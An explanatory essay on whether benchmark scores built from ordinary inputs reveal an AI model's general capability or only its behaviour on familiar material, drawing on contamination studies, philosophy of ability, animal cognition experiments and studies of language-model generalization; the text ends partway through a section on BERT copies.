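# Do benchmarks built from ordinary inputs measure an AI model's capability, or only its behaviour in ordinary contexts?

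## What separates a model's capability from its behaviour on ordinary inputs?

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, to compare artificial intelligence models. A benchmark might consist of several hundred programming problems, scored by how many the model solves. Developers, regulators and customers then take the score as a measure of what the model can do, but that inference is not always safe. Most benchmark items resemble the material on which the model trained, and a model can do well on familiar material in more than one way.

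Two programs can give the same answers on ordinary inputs and still differ in capability. Suppose both add whole numbers. One looks up each answer in a stored table of all 5,050 pairs of numbers whose sum is below 100. The other uses the carrying procedure that children learn at school. On a benchmark of 200 sums, all below 100, both score 100 per cent. But when asked for 58 + 67, the carrying program prints 125, while the table program prints nothing because its table has no such entry. The table program fails on every sum of 100 or more, all of which the carrying program gets right, but the benchmark doesn't test any of them. Even if ten of its 200 sums were that large, the table program would still score 95 per cent.

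Now suppose that nobody wrote these programs and that each came out of training, the process in which a model adjusts itself to many examples. The training distribution is the range of inputs in those examples and how often each kind appears. An ordinary input is of a kind common in training or everyday use, while an out-of-distribution input, or unusual input, is rare in the training distribution or absent from it. If the examples included only sums below 100, 23 + 34 would be an ordinary input and 58 + 67 would be an out-of-distribution one. A model's mechanism is the internal process that turns an input into an answer. Looking up the table is also a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on ordinary inputs but is not the rule that the test's makers wanted to measure.

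The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) say in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that a model relying on a giant table of memorised sums cannot add, because it could not apply them to new cases. They argue that a network that had learned a general algorithm could be competent, even if the algorithm looked nothing like the human one.

### How unusual is an unusual input?

The border between ordinary and unusual inputs is sharp for the adding programs but gradual for a language model, which learns to predict text from much of the internet. Outsiders can seldom tell where a given test item falls, because most commercial developers keep their training data private. Even someone with access to the data couldn't settle this just by searching for the item's exact words.

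In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates of test items. A semantic duplicate is worded differently from the test item but poses the same task, or one that covers it. For example, one test item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a function that does this with different code. The team searched a 1 per cent sample of the data from the first, general stage of training and all the data from the later stages. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, and for 76 per cent of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. Developers filter their data for test items, but no single filter the team tried removed more than 6.5 per cent of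 these duplicates.

A language model judged which pairs were duplicates. It wrongly accepted up to 5.5 per cent of non-duplicate pairs in a check against human labels. That error rate matters when each test item has a hundred or more candidates, so a stronger model rechecked the pairs the first had flagged. The team treats its figures as lower bounds because the judge also missed a fair number of real duplicates and the search left out most of the early training data.

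The team found no near matches for MuSR, a set of reasoning problems. But when they trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the MuSR items, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the untouched half. Accuracy stayed flat on a related benchmark of detective puzzles, though this is weak evidence because the model scored near chance on them to begin with. The MuSR gains show that training on similar items can raise a model's score on items it hasn't seen word for word.

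### Competence and performance

The distinction between having an ability and displaying it predates language models. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language in actual situations. In Chomsky's account, linguistic theory describes an ideal speaker-listener who is unaffected by memory limits, distraction or slips of the tongue. One of Chomsky's example sentences begins "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". The rules of English permit it, but hardly anyone can follow it at first hearing, a difficulty Chomsky attributed to memory rather than grammar.

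The carrying program can show the same gap. If its display has room for only two digits, it prints 25 instead of 125 for 58 + 67. Its procedure for adding still works, because the display isn't part of it.

Millière and Rathkopf restate the distinction between competence and performance without referring to knowledge, because that term suits people better than software. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Performance can be good without competence, as when a student passes an exam by cheating, or poor despite it, as when a student panics and fails.

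Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines, drawing on developmental psychology. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. Yet when psychologists stage a puppet show, babies stare longer at an object floating with nothing under it than at one resting on a surface, as if surprised. They seem to know about gravity, but poor control of their hands had hidden that knowledge. Other failures persist even when an obvious obstacle is removed. Chimpanzees that grow up around people do not learn to speak, possibly because of their vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among humans and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, which made the failure look much more like a missing competence.

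Firestone wants comparisons of people and machines to hold both to the same standard. Experimenters can impose human limits on the machine, impose the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. Zhou and Firestone imposed a machine's limits on people. Some image classifiers confidently label certain patterns of noise "crossword puzzle", which is less absurd given that they must choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone showed people the same patterns with labels from that list, people agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

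Kim and colleagues found another odd failure when they trained nine image networks of the time to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one version of the task, which people learn from six examples, the best network was not significantly above chance after a million examples. The shapes were simple, and people and networks had the same two possible answers, so Firestone concludes that these networks really lacked the ability.

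The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to language models, listing prompt format, context length and limits on the output among the things that can depress a model's performance. It is less settled whether the distinction fits these models as well as it fits people. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, points out that many human failures have temporary causes, which experimenters can control. Bad test conditions can also make a model look worse than it is, but Millière doubts that this is what linguists in Chomsky's tradition mean by the distinction. A closer parallel would be a model in which the circuit that computes the right answer is sometimes overridden by a competing circuit. Researchers would have to look inside the model to find this.

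### When does a model "try"?

If competence is what a system would do under good conditions, we need to specify those conditions and what counts as doing it. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose an answer for language models. They start from the view they think most practitioners hold, that a model can do X if it reliably succeeds at X under some set of conditions.

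A model can respond correctly to ordinary inputs without having the capability being tested. Suppose Kevin sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. He may have already seen all these vases with their labels, or he may be sorting by wear and tear, and the forgeries happen to be the more worn ones. Either way, his perfect record is no evidence that he is skilled at detecting forgeries. Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-4 had largely memorised a set of cause-and-effect pairs that researchers used to test causal reasoning. And if a user tells a model to output 57 whatever comes next, then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without adding.

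On Harding and Sharadin's conditional analysis, a model can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which it reliably succeeds when it "tries" to do X. A model "tries" to add when the best explanation of its output is that it is adding, rather than guessing, multiplying or repeating a number from the prompt. This use of "tries" doesn't assume that the model has a will or intentions.

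They turn this into a test that an evaluator can run:

- Change something that matters to the task, such as 23 to 24, and the output should change.
- Change something that does not matter, such as "What is 23 + 34?" to "What is the sum of 23 and 34?", and the output should stay the same.

A model instructed to output 57 fails the test when the number changes. A model instructed to name a random number between 50 and 60 might also output 57, but its answer would not stay the same when the wording changed. The evaluator queries the model many times under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail the test, and checks the rest for correctness. Some of the remaining answers may be wrong, since a model can try to do a task and fail. If the remaining answers are reliably correct under at least one set of conditions, the model has the capability.

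"Reliably" also needs defining. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every next word at random. It has some chance of answering any query correctly, but nobody would say it has an ability for that reason, so success has to hold across a range of queries. Harding and Sharadin set no general threshold for reliability. For a harmful capability such as producing hate speech, a single success may be cause for concern.

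Two models can have the same pass rate over repeated attempts even though one solves more of the tasks at least once. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with ten tasks and four attempts at each. A model that always solves six tasks and never solves the other four has a pass rate of 60 per cent. A model that solves nine tasks on some attempts, but none on all four, can have the same pass rate if it succeeds in 24 of the 40 attempts. The paper treats the nine tasks as ones the second model can do, though not reliably. On the conditional analysis, the model would be capable of them only if it succeeded reliably under some set of conditions.

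The core of a language model is a function that takes a list of tokens, the word fragments in which the model handles text, and returns a score for every token that might come next. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with this function and treat everything around it as background, including the tokenizer that cuts text into fragments, the rule that picks a token from the scores, and the prompt that turns a bare query, such as the pair (23, 34), into a question in English. Commercial products add hidden instructions and content filters. Changing these can greatly affect performance without changing the function, so the analysis requires some favourable set of conditions rather than one standard set. For the same reason, Harding and Sharadin would compare two models each under the conditions that suit it best, provided that the model is still trying to do the task under those conditions.

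They admit that the boundary is a convention, and that adding elaborate machinery around a model may be better seen as making a new model. Van Duijn and colleagues make a similar point about agents, in which a program called the harness runs the model in a loop and gives it tools. An ability the model lacks on its own may belong to the whole system.

The analysis has a weakness familiar from older accounts of human ability. Suppose developers trained a model to refuse so thoroughly that no prompt could get it to try to write hate speech. "If it tried, it would succeed" might still be true, though it seems natural to say that the model had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin can repair this by asking whether anything the model is at all likely to do would lead to the result. They also concede that it can be hard to tell which changes to an input matter to the task, and that behaviour alone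 never settles which explanation of an output is best.

The table program raises another difficulty for the definition. On small sums it passes the test for trying, because its answer changes when the numbers change but not when only the wording does. On large sums it prints nothing whatever the numbers are, so it fails the test, and the evaluator discards those blanks as cases in which it did not try, leaving a perfect record. Harding and Sharadin warn against crediting a model with an ability when it tries on only a narrow range of queries, and that warning is needed here because the definition alone does not rule the program out.

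To guard against coincidence, they propose looking for inputs on which the rival explanations predict different outputs, such as sums of 100 or more for the two adding programs. But they allow only inputs that the model could receive in the setting where people will use it. If an auctioneer handles only vases that Kevin has already seen, Kevin can detect forgeries there, even though he has no general ability to do so. By the same reasoning, the table program can add in a shop where no bill reaches 100. This is a serious argument for testing under ordinary conditions, as long as those conditions don't change.

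Some researchers define capability without referring to "trying". *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines it as a model's stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. A single failure therefore doesn't establish a lack of capability, since it might come from ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer. This definition is easier to apply than the conditional analysis. It also means that the two adding programs have the same capability until the test includes a group of large sums.

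### Three claims that one score may have to support

The most modest claim to draw from the perfect score on 200 small sums is that the model answers items like these correctly. If the sums are a random sample, ordinary statistics gives 95 per cent confidence that the error rate on sums of that kind is below about 1.5 per cent (three divided by the sample size). This bound applies only to the population the sample came from. If people care about problems that are new to the model, and the test items closely resemble its training data, the sample came from the wrong population.

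A stronger claim is that the model would also be right across a wider range, such as all sums of numbers up to a million. Testing more small sums doesn't support this claim, because a model that got all 5,050 right could still be looking them up in a table. Support has to come from testing sums in the wider range, or from a reason to think that whatever works on small sums also works on large ones. Claims about capability are usually of this kind, and they are incomplete without a stated range and conditions.

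A claim that the model reaches its answers by a particular mechanism, such as carrying, is logically separate from the claim about range. A program that adds by counting, going up 67 times from 58 to find 58 + 67, gets every sum right by a different mechanism. The carrying program with the two-digit display carries correctly but still gets 58 + 67 wrong. The shopkeeper with small bills can ignore the mechanism. But a bank that cannot list its future sums may have no better evidence than the mechanism for how the program will handle sums nobody has tried.

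## Why can a system look more capable in the environment that shaped it?

A bank that cannot list its future sums can also ask how its adding program was made, since a program's history makes some mechanisms more likely than others. An organism's ecological niche is the environment to which its ancestors adapted. By analogy, a model's niche is the set of inputs and pressures that shaped it in training. If the table program was trained on sums below 100, those sums were its niche, and it has never failed on them.

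The argument from the niche generalises this case:

1. Selection or training rewards a system for succeeding in one environment, not for how it would do elsewhere.
2. A cheap rule, which relies on regularities peculiar to that environment, often succeeds there as well as a general rule would.
3. Where both succeed, the rewards do not favour the general rule, and any extra cost of building or running it counts against it.
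4. Therefore, success in that environment does not show which rule the system is using.

A system's success in the environment that shaped it does not prove that it has the general rule, though it may have it. An observer who sees the system only in that environment will tend to overrate it, because the observer usually has the general rule in mind. Most of the dispute is over the second premise's claim that a simple rule is often enough. How often this is true depends on the environment, and some environments may be so varied that hardly any simple rule is enough.

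### A wasp and a gull chick

The favourite example is a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The female paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance. She goes in alone, as if to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. In the first volume of his *Souvenirs entomologiques* (1879), the French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre described moving the cricket a short way off while the wasp was underground. She came out, dragged it back to the entrance and went down to inspect the burrow again. Fabre did this about forty times with one wasp, and each time she went back down before taking the cricket in.

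A paralysed cricket normally stays where the wasp puts it, so the wasp would behave the same way whether its rule was "inspect the burrow whenever the cricket reaches the entrance" or "inspect the burrow unless you have just done so". The two rules produce different behaviour only when someone moves the cricket during the inspection, as Fabre did.

Later writers, among them Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett, made the wasp a standard example of mindless routine. The philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the history of the anecdote in *The Sphex story* (2013) and found that most retellings leave out Fabre's result from another colony, where the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after he had moved it two or three times. The forty repetitions were real, but not every wasp of the species behaves that way. Inspecting again may not be stupid either, since something might have entered the burrow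 while the wasp was fetching her cricket. The story is therefore a good illustration of the argument but weak evidence for it.

The biologist Niko Tinbergen provided better evidence. A herring gull has a yellow bill with a red spot near the tip, and its chicks peck at the bill to be fed. In experiments published in 1950, Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck showed models to newly hatched chicks and counted the pecks. A thin red rod with white bands drew more pecks than a lifelike model of a gull's head. Tinbergen also reported that an oystercatcher would try to brood a giant artificial egg rather than its own. Biologists call such objects supernormal stimuli because they draw a stronger response than natural ones do.

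In the nest, the rules "peck at your parent's bill" and "peck at something long, thin and red with sharp contrasts" lead a chick to peck at the same thing. The rod shows that the chick's rule is closer to the second, but a gull colony has no striped rods, so the chick still gets fed. If a capability is relative to the setting where it will be used, as Harding and Sharadin argue with the vase sorter, then the chick can find its parent's bill. The rod matters to someone who wants to know what the chick would do in a different setting.

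### Did the animals learn to match?

Fabre and Tinbergen could not choose the niche that shaped their animals. In a laboratory, the experimenter decides what the animal meets in training and can then see which rule it learns. Psychologists have used a task called matching to sample in this way. The animal sees a sample picture and then two or more others, and it earns food by choosing the one that matches the sample.

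In 1967 Farrer gave chimpanzees a task of this kind, with a brief delay between the sample and the choices. They soon chose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time, as an animal would if it had learned the rule "choose the same one". Control conditions showed that they had learned 17 separate conditional discriminations, each of the form "in this case, choose that". The experiment is one of the cautionary examples in *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations*, a paper that urges people who test language models to borrow the methods of animal psychology. The 17 discriminations amount to a lookup table, which gives the same answers as the rule within the training set.

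Training on a larger set of examples can improve performance on new ones. Bodily and colleagues (2008) tested this with pigeons, in an experiment described in *Temporal dynamics of task switching and abstract-concept learning in pigeons* (Daniel, Cook and Katz, 2015). The birds first learned to match with only three pictures. On pictures they had never seen, they chose correctly half the time, no better than guessing between two options. The experimenters then doubled the training set eight times, from 3 to 768 pictures, and tested the same birds on new pictures after each stage. By the end, the pigeons were over 80 per cent correct on new pictures, as accurate as they were on the training set.

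The number of possible displays may explain why. With three pictures there are only 12, because each of the three samples can appear with either of two wrong choices, and the right answer can go in either of two positions. With 768 pictures there are more than 1.1 million. A pigeon that ignored position and memorized one response per sample would still have to remember 768 responses, whereas a pigeon that learned the matching rule would need only that rule, however many pictures there were.

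This is the main reply to the argument from the niche. In a wide niche, a general rule can be easier to learn than many narrow ones. If so, success across a wide niche is evidence that the system learned the general rule, and the argument's second premise fails for systems whose training was varied enough.

#### How good is the evidence from pigeons?

A pigeon can score above chance on new pictures without having learned the rule. Suppose a bird is 90 per cent correct on its training pictures and 70 per cent correct on new ones, where guessing would give 50. It might be applying the rule on half of the new trials and guessing on the rest, or it might have no rule and be responding to new pictures that resemble old ones. Katz, Wright and Bodily, in *Issues in the Comparative Cognition of Abstract-Concept Learning*, therefore count a concept as fully learned only when the animal does as well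 on new items as on familiar ones. The pigeons trained on 768 pictures met that standard.

The new items must also be new to the animal, not just to the experimenter. One early study trained pigeons to match red and green, then tested them on yellow and blue, and they did reasonably well. But *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* points out that pigeons tend to treat yellow as similar to red and blue as similar to green, so the birds may have been giving their old responses to slightly odd versions of red and green. The duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found in the training data of Olmo 3 raise the same problem for language models.

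Bodily and colleagues used the same birds throughout, so by the time the birds had seen the most pictures, they had also had the most practice. Practice alone might have taught them the rule. Nakamura, Wright and colleagues later removed some of this doubt in *Concept Learning Carryover Effects From the Initial Training Set in Pigeons* by starting separate groups of pigeons on 32, 64 or 1,024 pictures. The task was slightly different, since the birds judged whether two pictures were the same. The groups that started with 64 and 1,024 pictures learned only somewhat more slowly than the others and did better on new pictures. The group that started with 32 also did better on new pictures than an earlier group that had started with 8 and worked up to 32. Both groups were training on sets of the same size by then, so starting with a small set seems to have an effect that training on a larger one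 does not immediately remove.

A general rule can also be learned from a narrow training set. In *Concept Learning and Learning Strategies*, groups of four pigeons trained on the same three pictures, but the groups had to peck the sample 0, 1, 10 or 20 times before choosing. The more a group had to peck, the better it learned the relation between sample and choice, and the birds that pecked 20 times matched new pictures as a bird with the full concept would. Inferring a shortcut from a narrow training set can therefore be a mistake, as can inferring a general rule from good performance.

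The pigeons that failed may also have had a rule but shied away from the new pictures, since pigeons are wary of unfamiliar things. *Sameness May Be a Natural Concept That Does Not Require Learning* describes an experiment that avoided this problem by using colours the birds already knew, in combinations they had not met. The experimenters trained some pigeons to choose the matching colour and others to choose the one that did not match, then replaced one of the two options. The results suggested that both groups were looking for the match, either to choose it or to avoid it. If that is right, pigeons that seem to have memorised their responses may have had some notion of sameness all along, and training on hundreds of pictures may have helped partly by making them less wary of new ones. Wariness doesn't easily explain the effect of extra pecking, though, since all of those birds had trained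 on the same three pictures.

Daniel and colleagues went on to show that an animal's behaviour with familiar pictures can hide what it learned earlier. They took three pigeons trained to match pictures and three trained for equally long to choose the picture that did not match. All six then practised a new routine, in which matching earned food in the first half of each session and non-matching earned it in the second. In the last ten sessions of practice, the two groups behaved alike on the training pictures, shifting gradually from matching to non-matching as the session went on. The experimenters then added new pictures. In both halves of the session, the birds with a history of matching tended to match these pictures, and the birds with a history of non-matching tended not to. Only four pigeons reached this test, so the result needs repeating.

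### What must a language model keep apart?

A language model's niche is text, and it is far larger than any set of pictures shown to a pigeon. This supports the reply from breadth. But a broad niche can still be narrow in places, and what matters for any one ability is whether the training text ever calls for it. A theorem in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) makes this precise.

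A model in training reads the beginning of a text, which serves as the context, and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Its loss is its average surprise at the word that actually follows, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that word. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Dalla Riva imagines a finite list of states the world might be in, each of which affects what people write. An encoding specifies which of these states a model keeps apart and which it merges, so that it makes the same predictions for both. The theorem gives the lowest loss that any predictor can reach with a given encoding *p*:

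L\*(p) = H(Y | C, W) + average over contexts of Σₓ πₓ JSₓ

The first term is the uncertainty about the next word Y that remains when both the context C and the state of the world W are known. No model can avoid it. The second term is the extra surprise caused by merging states. The sum runs over the groups of merged states, and πₓ is the probability that the world is in group x. JSₓ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which here measures the extra surprise from using one blended prediction for the whole group when each state has its own correct prediction. The second term is zero if and only if merged states have the same correct predictions in practically every context that occurs in training.

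Suppose that a town's only bridge is equally likely to be open or closed, and that the first line of each text about the town reveals which. In 99.9 per cent of contexts, the state of the bridge makes no difference to the next word. In the other 0.1 per cent, such as after "the bridge is", the next word is "open" in one state and "closed" in the other. In those contexts, a model that distinguishes the two states predicts the right word with certainty and has a loss of 0 bits, while a model that merges them can do no better than give each word a probability of one half, for a loss of 1 bit. Merging therefore raises the average loss over all contexts by only 0.001 bits per word. If nobody ever writes about whether the bridge is open, merging doesn't raise the loss at all.

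A model that reaches the minimum training loss must therefore keep every distinction that matters even slightly in its training contexts. It can drop distinctions that do not matter there, but it does not have to, because the loss is just as low for a model that keeps every distinction it can.

The distinction would be dropped only under some further pressure towards simplicity. Dalla Riva models this pressure by adding a penalty, β, for every bit of information that the encoding keeps about the world. Keeping the state of the bridge takes 1 bit and saves 0.001 bits of loss per word, so it is worthwhile only if β is below 0.001. If the bridge were closed just 1 per cent of the time, merging the two states would add only about 0.00008 bits of loss per word. But keeping them distinct would also take proportionally less information, so the threshold would still be 0.001. In this example, whether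 the distinction survives depends on how often it is needed to predict the training text.

Ordinary training does not add this complexity penalty to the loss, and Dalla Riva leaves open whether it favours simplicity strongly enough to have a similar effect. The theorem therefore supports the claim that next-word training does not reward distinctions that its contexts never test, but it doesn't establish that real models lack those distinctions.

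Adding new kinds of context to the training text can force the best model to separate states it could previously merge, while every separation it already needed remains necessary. Dalla Riva tested this with a very small language model and code in Lisp, a programming language that uses many nested brackets. He measured how much less predictable the code became for the model when its brackets were shuffled. This gap was effectively zero (−0.002) for a model trained on code with the brackets removed, 0.46 when a tenth of the training code had its brackets, and 0.78 when all of it did. The model had no labels marking which code was well formed, so it learned the distinction just by predicting text in which brackets mattered.

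Another experiment supports the theory less strongly. Small models trained on English, French and German predicted Italian and Finnish less well, and did even worse on the Voynich manuscript, a medieval book in an undeciphered script. The models also disagreed with one another more as the text became less familiar. The theory predicts this pattern, but almost anyone would expect it without knowing the theory.

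#### How far does the theorem reach?

The theorem describes the best predictions an encoding allows. It doesn't guarantee that training will find them, and a large commercial model may fall short for reasons unrelated to its niche. A model can also keep a distinction but fail to use it. Dalla Riva calls the resulting loss a decoding gap, and suggests that letting a model write out intermediate steps may narrow it. In the small experiments, Dalla Riva could list every relevant state and context and compute the quantities directly. Nobody can do this for a commercial model, so the theory yields only rough comparative predictions there. For example, it predicts that models with similar training will agree on distinctions that often matter and diverge on those that rarely do.

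Next-word prediction is only part of what shapes a commercial model. Developers train it further on chosen tasks, and they keep and build on the models that do well in tests. Dalla Riva treats this further training and selection as a second niche, which can restore distinctions that the first, next-word prediction, barely rewarded. For example, whether code is correct may have little effect on the next word but a large effect on whether developers keep the model.

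The framework also implies that tests built from ordinary inputs can understate a system's capability. A model may treat two states alike in every context that occurs in training, yet respond to them differently in some other context. Ordinary inputs would then never reveal that it can tell them apart.

### Ciphers with likely and unlikely answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, used the training task of much larger models to predict where they would fail. (Autoregression is another name for predicting the next word from the words before it.) They reasoned that probability would affect such models even on tasks where it should be irrelevant, such as reversing a list, and made three predictions:

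- A model will be more accurate when the right answer is a likely piece of text.
- A model will be more accurate on a common task than on a rare one that is no more complex.
- A model will sometimes be more accurate when the input is likely text, but this effect will be weaker.

The first prediction follows from Bayes' rule. The probability of an answer given the input is proportional to how well the answer fits the input multiplied by how probable the answer was beforehand. In a cipher only one answer fits, so a perfect decoder could ignore the second factor. But suppose a model measures fit slightly inaccurately, and gives 0.9 to the correct sentence and 0.1 to a near miss. If the near miss is a hundred times more common in ordinary text, its combined score is 10, against 0.9 for the correct sentence. GPT-4 made errors of this kind, such as decoding "chanted" as "changed" in a message about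 people's names that "were chanted for security reasons".

McCoy and colleagues tested five models on 11 tasks: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 3, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3. One task was to decode messages in which each letter had been shifted 13 places along the alphabet, a cipher that people use online to hide spoilers and puzzle answers. GPT-4 got 51 per cent right when the decoded message was an ordinary sentence, but 13 per cent when it was an unlikely string such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?", even though the decoding steps are the same.

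The contrast was even sharper for the second prediction. The team tried every shift from 1 to 25. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in a large sample of web text, and fewer than 3 per cent for every other shift. Someone who tested it only on a shift of 13 might have concluded that it could decode shift ciphers in general, if not very reliably. Claude 3 was also best at 13 but did well on some rare shifts, so the same test would have been a better guide to what it could do. As the team had expected, the likelihood of the input made little difference on most tasks. The exception was recalling public figures' birthdays, which a model cannot work out and must have seen before.

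McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks are harder for these models than others, not that the models are incapable of them. They mostly used plain prompts. When they asked GPT-4 to work through the ciphers step by step, it did much better, though the differences between likely and unlikely answers and between common and rare shifts remained. They didn't run the same tests on people, who also find probable sentences easier to process. Favouring likely sentences is often an advantage, and is a fault only when the right sentence is an unlikely one. For example, if the coded message contained a typing error, a decoder that favoured sensible English would be more likely to recover what the sender meant.

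Those models date from 2023 and early 2024, and their scores are now out of date. Soon afterwards came reasoning models, which are given further training to work through a problem in steps before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on an early one, OpenAI's o1-preview. Its accuracy on the cipher still fell from 92 per cent for the most likely answers to 47 per cent for the least likely, though the lower figure was almost as high as GPT-4's accuracy on ordinary sentences.

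On rare versions of tasks, o1-preview did far better than its predecessors, and about as well as it did on the common versions. This fits the reply from breadth, or at least a relative of it, because training that rewarded working things out seems to have produced something closer to a general procedure. But o1-preview scored almost perfectly on some of these tasks, which left little room for a difference to appear, so the team made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted the list into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse order, which is much rarer in web text. With ciphers, it handled shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the answer was a likely sentence, but did worse on 12 than on 13 when the answer was less likely.

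The number of tokens o1-preview used also revealed differences between tasks that its accuracy concealed. OpenAI hid the model's intermediate steps but reported their token counts. When forming a word from the first letters of a list of words, o1-preview was right 100 per cent of the time. When it had to use the second letters, which people seldom do, it was right 99.9 per cent of the time but used far more tokens.

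## Can equal benchmark scores come from different mechanisms?

Two models can get the same score on a task while producing their answers in different ways. The scores don't show this difference, just as o1-preview's near-equal scores didn't show that some tasks took it more work than others. Philosophers described this problem decades before anyone could test it on language models.

### Two thought experiments

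Saul Kripke's version, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), uses a made-up operation called "quus". Quus gives the ordinary sum of two numbers if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. Every sum they have done fits both addition and quus. They now work out 68 + 57 and answer 125, and a sceptic asks why 125 is right and 5 is wrong, given what they have meant by "plus" until now.

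Kripke's sceptic concludes that nothing about the person's past, including past thoughts, settles what "plus" meant. People who evaluate software only want to know what a program will do next, but the first step of the argument applies to them too, because any finite list of right answers fits infinitely many rules. A program that adds correctly when the total is below 100 and prints 5 otherwise gets a perfect score on the benchmark of 200 small sums. Testing 58 + 67 would expose this program, but not one that goes wrong only when the total reaches a million.

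Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that holds a typed conversation. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. After each remark by the judge, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. Its replies would be as sensible as the programmers could make them, yet Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. A well-chosen sum can distinguish quus from addition, but the judge has no such question for Block's machine, which has a stored reply to everything the judge could type within the hour. Even perfect behaviour over the whole range of a test may therefore not show which mechanism produced it.

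Nobody could build this machine. If the judge could choose among ten remarks at each of a hundred turns, the machine would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block replied that this makes no difference to what intelligence is, but it matters to someone judging a real system, because a real system has limited memory. For example, a table of all sums of two numbers up to a million needs about a trillion entries. If a program with only a few megabytes of memory gets a large random sample of those sums right, it must be using some regularity in addition.

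Limited memory is a weak argument against quus, though, since "add, but print 5 from a million upwards" takes barely more memory to store than "add". Simplicity is a better argument, because if training tends to find the simplest rule that fits the examples, it will seldom produce an exception that the examples don't require. Kripke rejected this reply because simplicity can help someone choose between two hypotheses about what a person meant but cannot supply the fact that would make one of them true. An evaluator only needs to choose between hypotheses, so simplicity can still help. But many shortcuts are simpler than the rule the test is meant to measure, so a preference for simple rules makes some shortcuts more likely even as it makes quus less likely.

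### Equal loss, different behaviour

A language model has room for something like quus wherever its training text is silent. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, show this using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a model's probabilities are from those of its training distribution:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · log [p(x) / q(x)]

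The KL divergence between the training distribution and a model is the sum over all texts x of p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)), where p(x) is the probability of x in the training distribution and q(x) is the probability the model gives it. A model's expected loss is this divergence plus a constant, so two models with zero divergence both have the lowest possible expected loss, on the training distribution and on new test text from it. But a text that never occurs in the distribution has p(x) = 0 and adds nothing to the sum. If a user types an opening that never occurs there, the model still has to continue it, and the loss doesn't constrain how.

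The paper's worked example is a tiny language in which every string is a run of a's followed by an equal number of b's: ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. Every string therefore obeys two rules. It has as many a's as b's, and no a comes after a b. Given the prompt "aaab", a model with zero divergence must continue with "bb". The prompt "abaa" already breaks the rule about order. One model might add "bb", which gives three of each letter and so keeps the rule about numbers, while another might stop at once and break that rule too. Both models can have zero divergence, because no string in the language begins with "abaa".

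Reizinger and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on this language and gave it eight-letter prompts that didn't fit the grammar. Its completions made the numbers match an average of 43.7 per cent of the time over 20 training runs, compared with zero before training. They also trained two more models with an extra objective, using helpful examples for one and misleading examples for the other. All three reached the same minimal test loss, but they differed widely in how often they followed the rule.

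The other two models had extra training aimed at this behaviour, so they show only that such models can exist. The 43.7 per cent is more informative about ordinary training. Nothing in the loss rewarded the model for keeping the rule on those prompts, so the researchers attribute the result to inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to favour some solutions over others.

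Real language models give every text a nonzero probability, so the strict result doesn't apply to them. Reizinger and colleagues prove an approximate version for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They start with a simplified model of text that has this ability. For any divergence above zero, however small, there is another model within that divergence of the first that lacks the ability on sufficiently long prompts. Such long prompts are so rare that getting them wrong hardly affects the average loss, just as merging the two states of the town's bridge hardly affected it.

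Even two models that give identical outputs on every input may have different parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Further training can therefore change the two models differently.

### A hundred copies of BERT

These results show what equal loss permits. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) studied what training actually does. They trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on examples from a dataset called MNLI. The task is to read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. All the copies started from the same version of BERT and differed only in the starting values of a small classifier added on top and in the order of the training examples.

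On 9,815 ordinary test items, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1 per cent of the items. All the copies were right on 6,526 items, and all were wrong on 526.

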